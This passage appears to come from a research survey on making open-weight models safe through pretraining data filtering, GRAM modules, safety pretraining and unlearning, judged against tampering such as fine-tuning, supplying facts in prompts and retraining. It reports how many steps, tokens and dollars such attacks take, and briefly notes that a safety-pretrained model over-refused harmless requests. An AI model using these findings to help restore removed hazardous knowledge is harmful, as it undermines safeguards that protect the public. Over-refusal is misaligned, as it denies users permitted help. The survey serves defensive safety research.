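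The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% just by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

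The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the dangerous knowledge that had been removed from their training data. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training protections withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the post-training protections but did not give the filtered models any dangerous knowledge.

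This is still not much training in absolute terms. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $70 to $140 at $2 to $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be good training text, because creating the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000. A well-funded group could afford that, though an amateur might not.

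#### When the prompt supplies the facts

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore find and explain much of what its developer had left out.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can look up the passage doesn't need the model to read it to them. That is convincing for a single paragraph, but much less so for a model that can find, compare and explain fifty technical papers. However, a model without knowledge of a subject may be bad at searching for information about it, just as novices are worse at this than experts. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this directly in large models.

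Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material, did stop the models from using the supplied information. But no defence in the study worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

The models in the study were also weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right, and did not train any of the models to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. The results therefore do not show how filtering would affect a model like GLM-5.3.

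### How long does ignorance last?

A model's ignorance of a subject doesn't show how quickly it would learn it. If two people know no Portuguese but one speaks Spanish, that person will probably learn it sooner. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove a version of this point mathematically. They also found that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* depended heavily on how the weights represented the model, and that the filtered model's advantage could nearly vanish or reverse. Their runs were short, at under 300 steps, with three repetitions of each, but the results are still good evidence that a developer can't count on a filtered model to resist retraining just because it resisted one kind of attack.

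Other researchers have tried to make models more thoroughly ignorant of dangerous subjects. They mostly use medicine as a harmless stand-in, because small models can learn enough medicine to show a difference.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. An article on growing vegetables indoors, for instance, might lose only its sentence about food poisoning. A model can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

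Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents reduced the equivalent computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both factors grew with model size. The filtered models kept their general abilities, although they did slightly worse at biology. They also learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

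A factor of 7,000 sounds like years of protection, but a model can catch up by a much shorter route than repeating its pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how short. They also tried a stronger treatment, called suppression, in which they filtered the corpus and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made medical text less probable. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

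| Weights in the model | Filtering documents | Filtering words and phrases | Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
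| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering alone did, and its advantage grew with model size. But retraining that model still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

The two studies measured different things, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though they look much worse. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict the text of medical papers, and a model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of those papers well before it learns the facts in them. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models still scored lower than the filtered ones after a longer attack. A developer who wants to know whether a published model could help with a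 weapon should give more weight to the exam scores than to how well the model predicts papers.

### Knowledge that a developer can remove

Anthropic calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants one version for the public and another for vetted virologists has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid this, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The company AE Studio developed the method in collaboration with Anthropic.

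GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology, to every layer of the network. Training on virology text always updates the virology modules but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network. On ordinary text, the virology modules are usually switched off. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in these modules, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. The developer can keep the full model on its own machines for people it trusts, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

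The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With one module removed, the model was about as bad at that subject as a model trained on a corpus with the subject filtered out, and it was nearly as good as normal at everything else. Producing five versions this way took a fifth of the computing power needed to train five filtered models. The approach worked at every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

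Nobody can label every dangerous document, and GRAM also copes better than filtering with the ones that are missed. When the researchers labelled only half of the sensitive text, the filtered models still learned from the other half. On the subjects they were supposed not to know, they did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. GRAM did only as well as one that had completed 60%, apparently because its modules also absorbed much of the unlabelled text.

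Roland and colleagues tested whether further training would restore the missing knowledge, but used only about half a million tokens. GRAM did about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning, though they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what they removed. They also don't know what happens when a developer adds post-training, which is a large gap because Z.ai got all of GLM-5.3's improvement from post-training. In his July letter for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned the work as a possible way to make open weights safer. That description seems fair, since no one has yet applied the research to a leading model.

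### Better behaviour is a different goal

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also changed the pretraining corpus, but mainly to change how a model behaves. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite unsafe passages in a safer setting. For example, a web page with a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the worst material into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They also marked unsafe passages with a tag, so that software could later steer the model away from text likely to lead to the tag.

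Attacks on the resulting model, which has 1.7 billion weights, succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. It did as well as before on standard tests, although it refused somewhat more harmless requests. This is a good result for a model behind a chat page, where an attacker can only choose what to type. But someone with the weights can also retrain the model and leave out the steering software. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from this project and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones.

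They suggest this is because facts and tendencies come from different parts of the corpus. A precise fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, so a developer can remove them all. Rudeness, or a willingness to comply with requests, needs no special knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any text. The same may be true of the good behaviour that Tice and colleagues taught small models with stories about AIs, and someone else could presumably train it away.

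### Changing a finished model

Making an existing model forget something would cost far less than pretraining a new one. Researchers have tried many such unlearning methods, including deleting parts of the network, disrupting its internal activity, and simulating an attacker during training so that the model learns to resist. Developers of these methods often report that they withstand retraining on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the models, even the best methods fail within several hundred training steps. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

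Most of these methods seem to hide knowledge more than they remove it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six of them on three language models and found that the supposedly forgotten facts could still come out through other lines of reasoning. Hypothetically, a model that no longer names a scientist's birthplace might still correctly name the river that runs through it. The facts were also often easy to restore.

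Unlearning shouldn't be the main reason to consider a model safe to publish, but a developer might still use it on top of filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, the combination resisted some attacks better than either method alone, and circuit breaking protected against attacks that filtering missed, in which the prompt supplies the facts.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon consists of specific experimental results and laboratory techniques. These come from a fairly small set of papers, which developers could leave out of a model's training data without most users ever noticing. Developers of models for genetic sequences already use this approach. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the DNA model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses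 that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Further training can still improve some of the abilities this was meant to limit.

Filtering biology makes a model less useful, mostly to researchers in neighbouring fields, because the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make weapons. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model, the error on medical questions rose by 4.09, compared with 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general subjects. A developer can't easily avoid this by filtering more narrowly, because Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to last when it covers a whole field of science but not a niche topic.

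Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work. A model has to understand what code does to find a flaw in it, and a programmer needs the same understanding to fix the flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes AI's skill at finding flaws in public code to the large amount of training data available. A developer can remove tutorials on breaking into computers, but removing the code would ruin the model for programming, its most popular use. The weaknesses that limited gpt-oss in OpenAI's hacking tests were also general ones, which developers train away to make models better at all kinds of work.

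The best evidence from a large model comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro. By removing hacking material, Moonshot lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test by 9.5 points, but the model still seems better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model. GRAM's success with cybersecurity doesn't contradict this, because its cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, and the researchers tested how well the model predicted such papers, not how well it could hack.

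### Could a model work out what is missing?

A model that reasons well might reconstruct knowledge that its developer removed. A question posted under the GRAM work on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises this worry. Casper and colleagues also cite research in which language models inferred general facts from scattered clues in their training data.

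How much a model could work out for itself depends on the subject. Someone who understands how programs use memory can work out a method of attack they have never read about, and a model with a computer can test each idea in seconds. But if only experiments can show which mutation makes a particular virus spread more easily, the model can only guess, and someone would need a laboratory to check.

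Filtering could still quickly become less protective as models get better at guessing the facts it removed. Suppose a procedure depends on five of those facts, and a model has a 50% chance of guessing each one. It will get all five right about 3% of the time. A later model with a 90% chance for each will succeed about 59% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real facts may be much harder to guess, but they show why a developer shouldn't assume that filtering will protect a strong model as well as it protected a weak one. The published experiments used models that could barely reason, so they provide almost no evidence on this question.

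### Problems that remain open

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Nine bear on whether a model can be made safe to publish:

| Open problem | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of harm filtering can prevent | Dangerous and useful abilities can be closely intertwined |
| How to filter more languages, media and data | Mistakes may appear only at the end of a long training run |
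| How abilities arise from training data | Harmless documents may together teach something dangerous |
| How to make unlearning last | Methods resist the attacks they trained against, but often not others |
| How to give a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures | The false beliefs may not hold up, or may spread to other subjects |
| How to stop a model from using dangerous information it finds | The defences that work do not survive retraining |
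| How to build standard tests of tampering | Results change with the details of the attack |
| Which modifications to include in a worst-case test | Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning |
| How to find the strongest attacks and defences | Nobody can afford to try every combination |

*Deep Ignorance* tried to teach filtered models false beliefs by adding incorrect versions of the sensitive biology documents, written by a language model, to the training text. This often backfired, raising the models' scores on the dangerous-biology test, perhaps because even wrong biology helped them guess the answers.

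The remaining seven problems concern checking thousands of published models, giving partial access, and tracing where models go.

Progress on filtering also depends on what companies disclose. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could easily afford experiments on filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the corpus for gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues describe the result as ineffective. But model cards often omit how much text a developer removed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filtered too little or whether filtering works less well in bigger models. The next developer should filter more if OpenAI filtered too little, but may be giving up useful biology for very little safety if filtering fails in large models.
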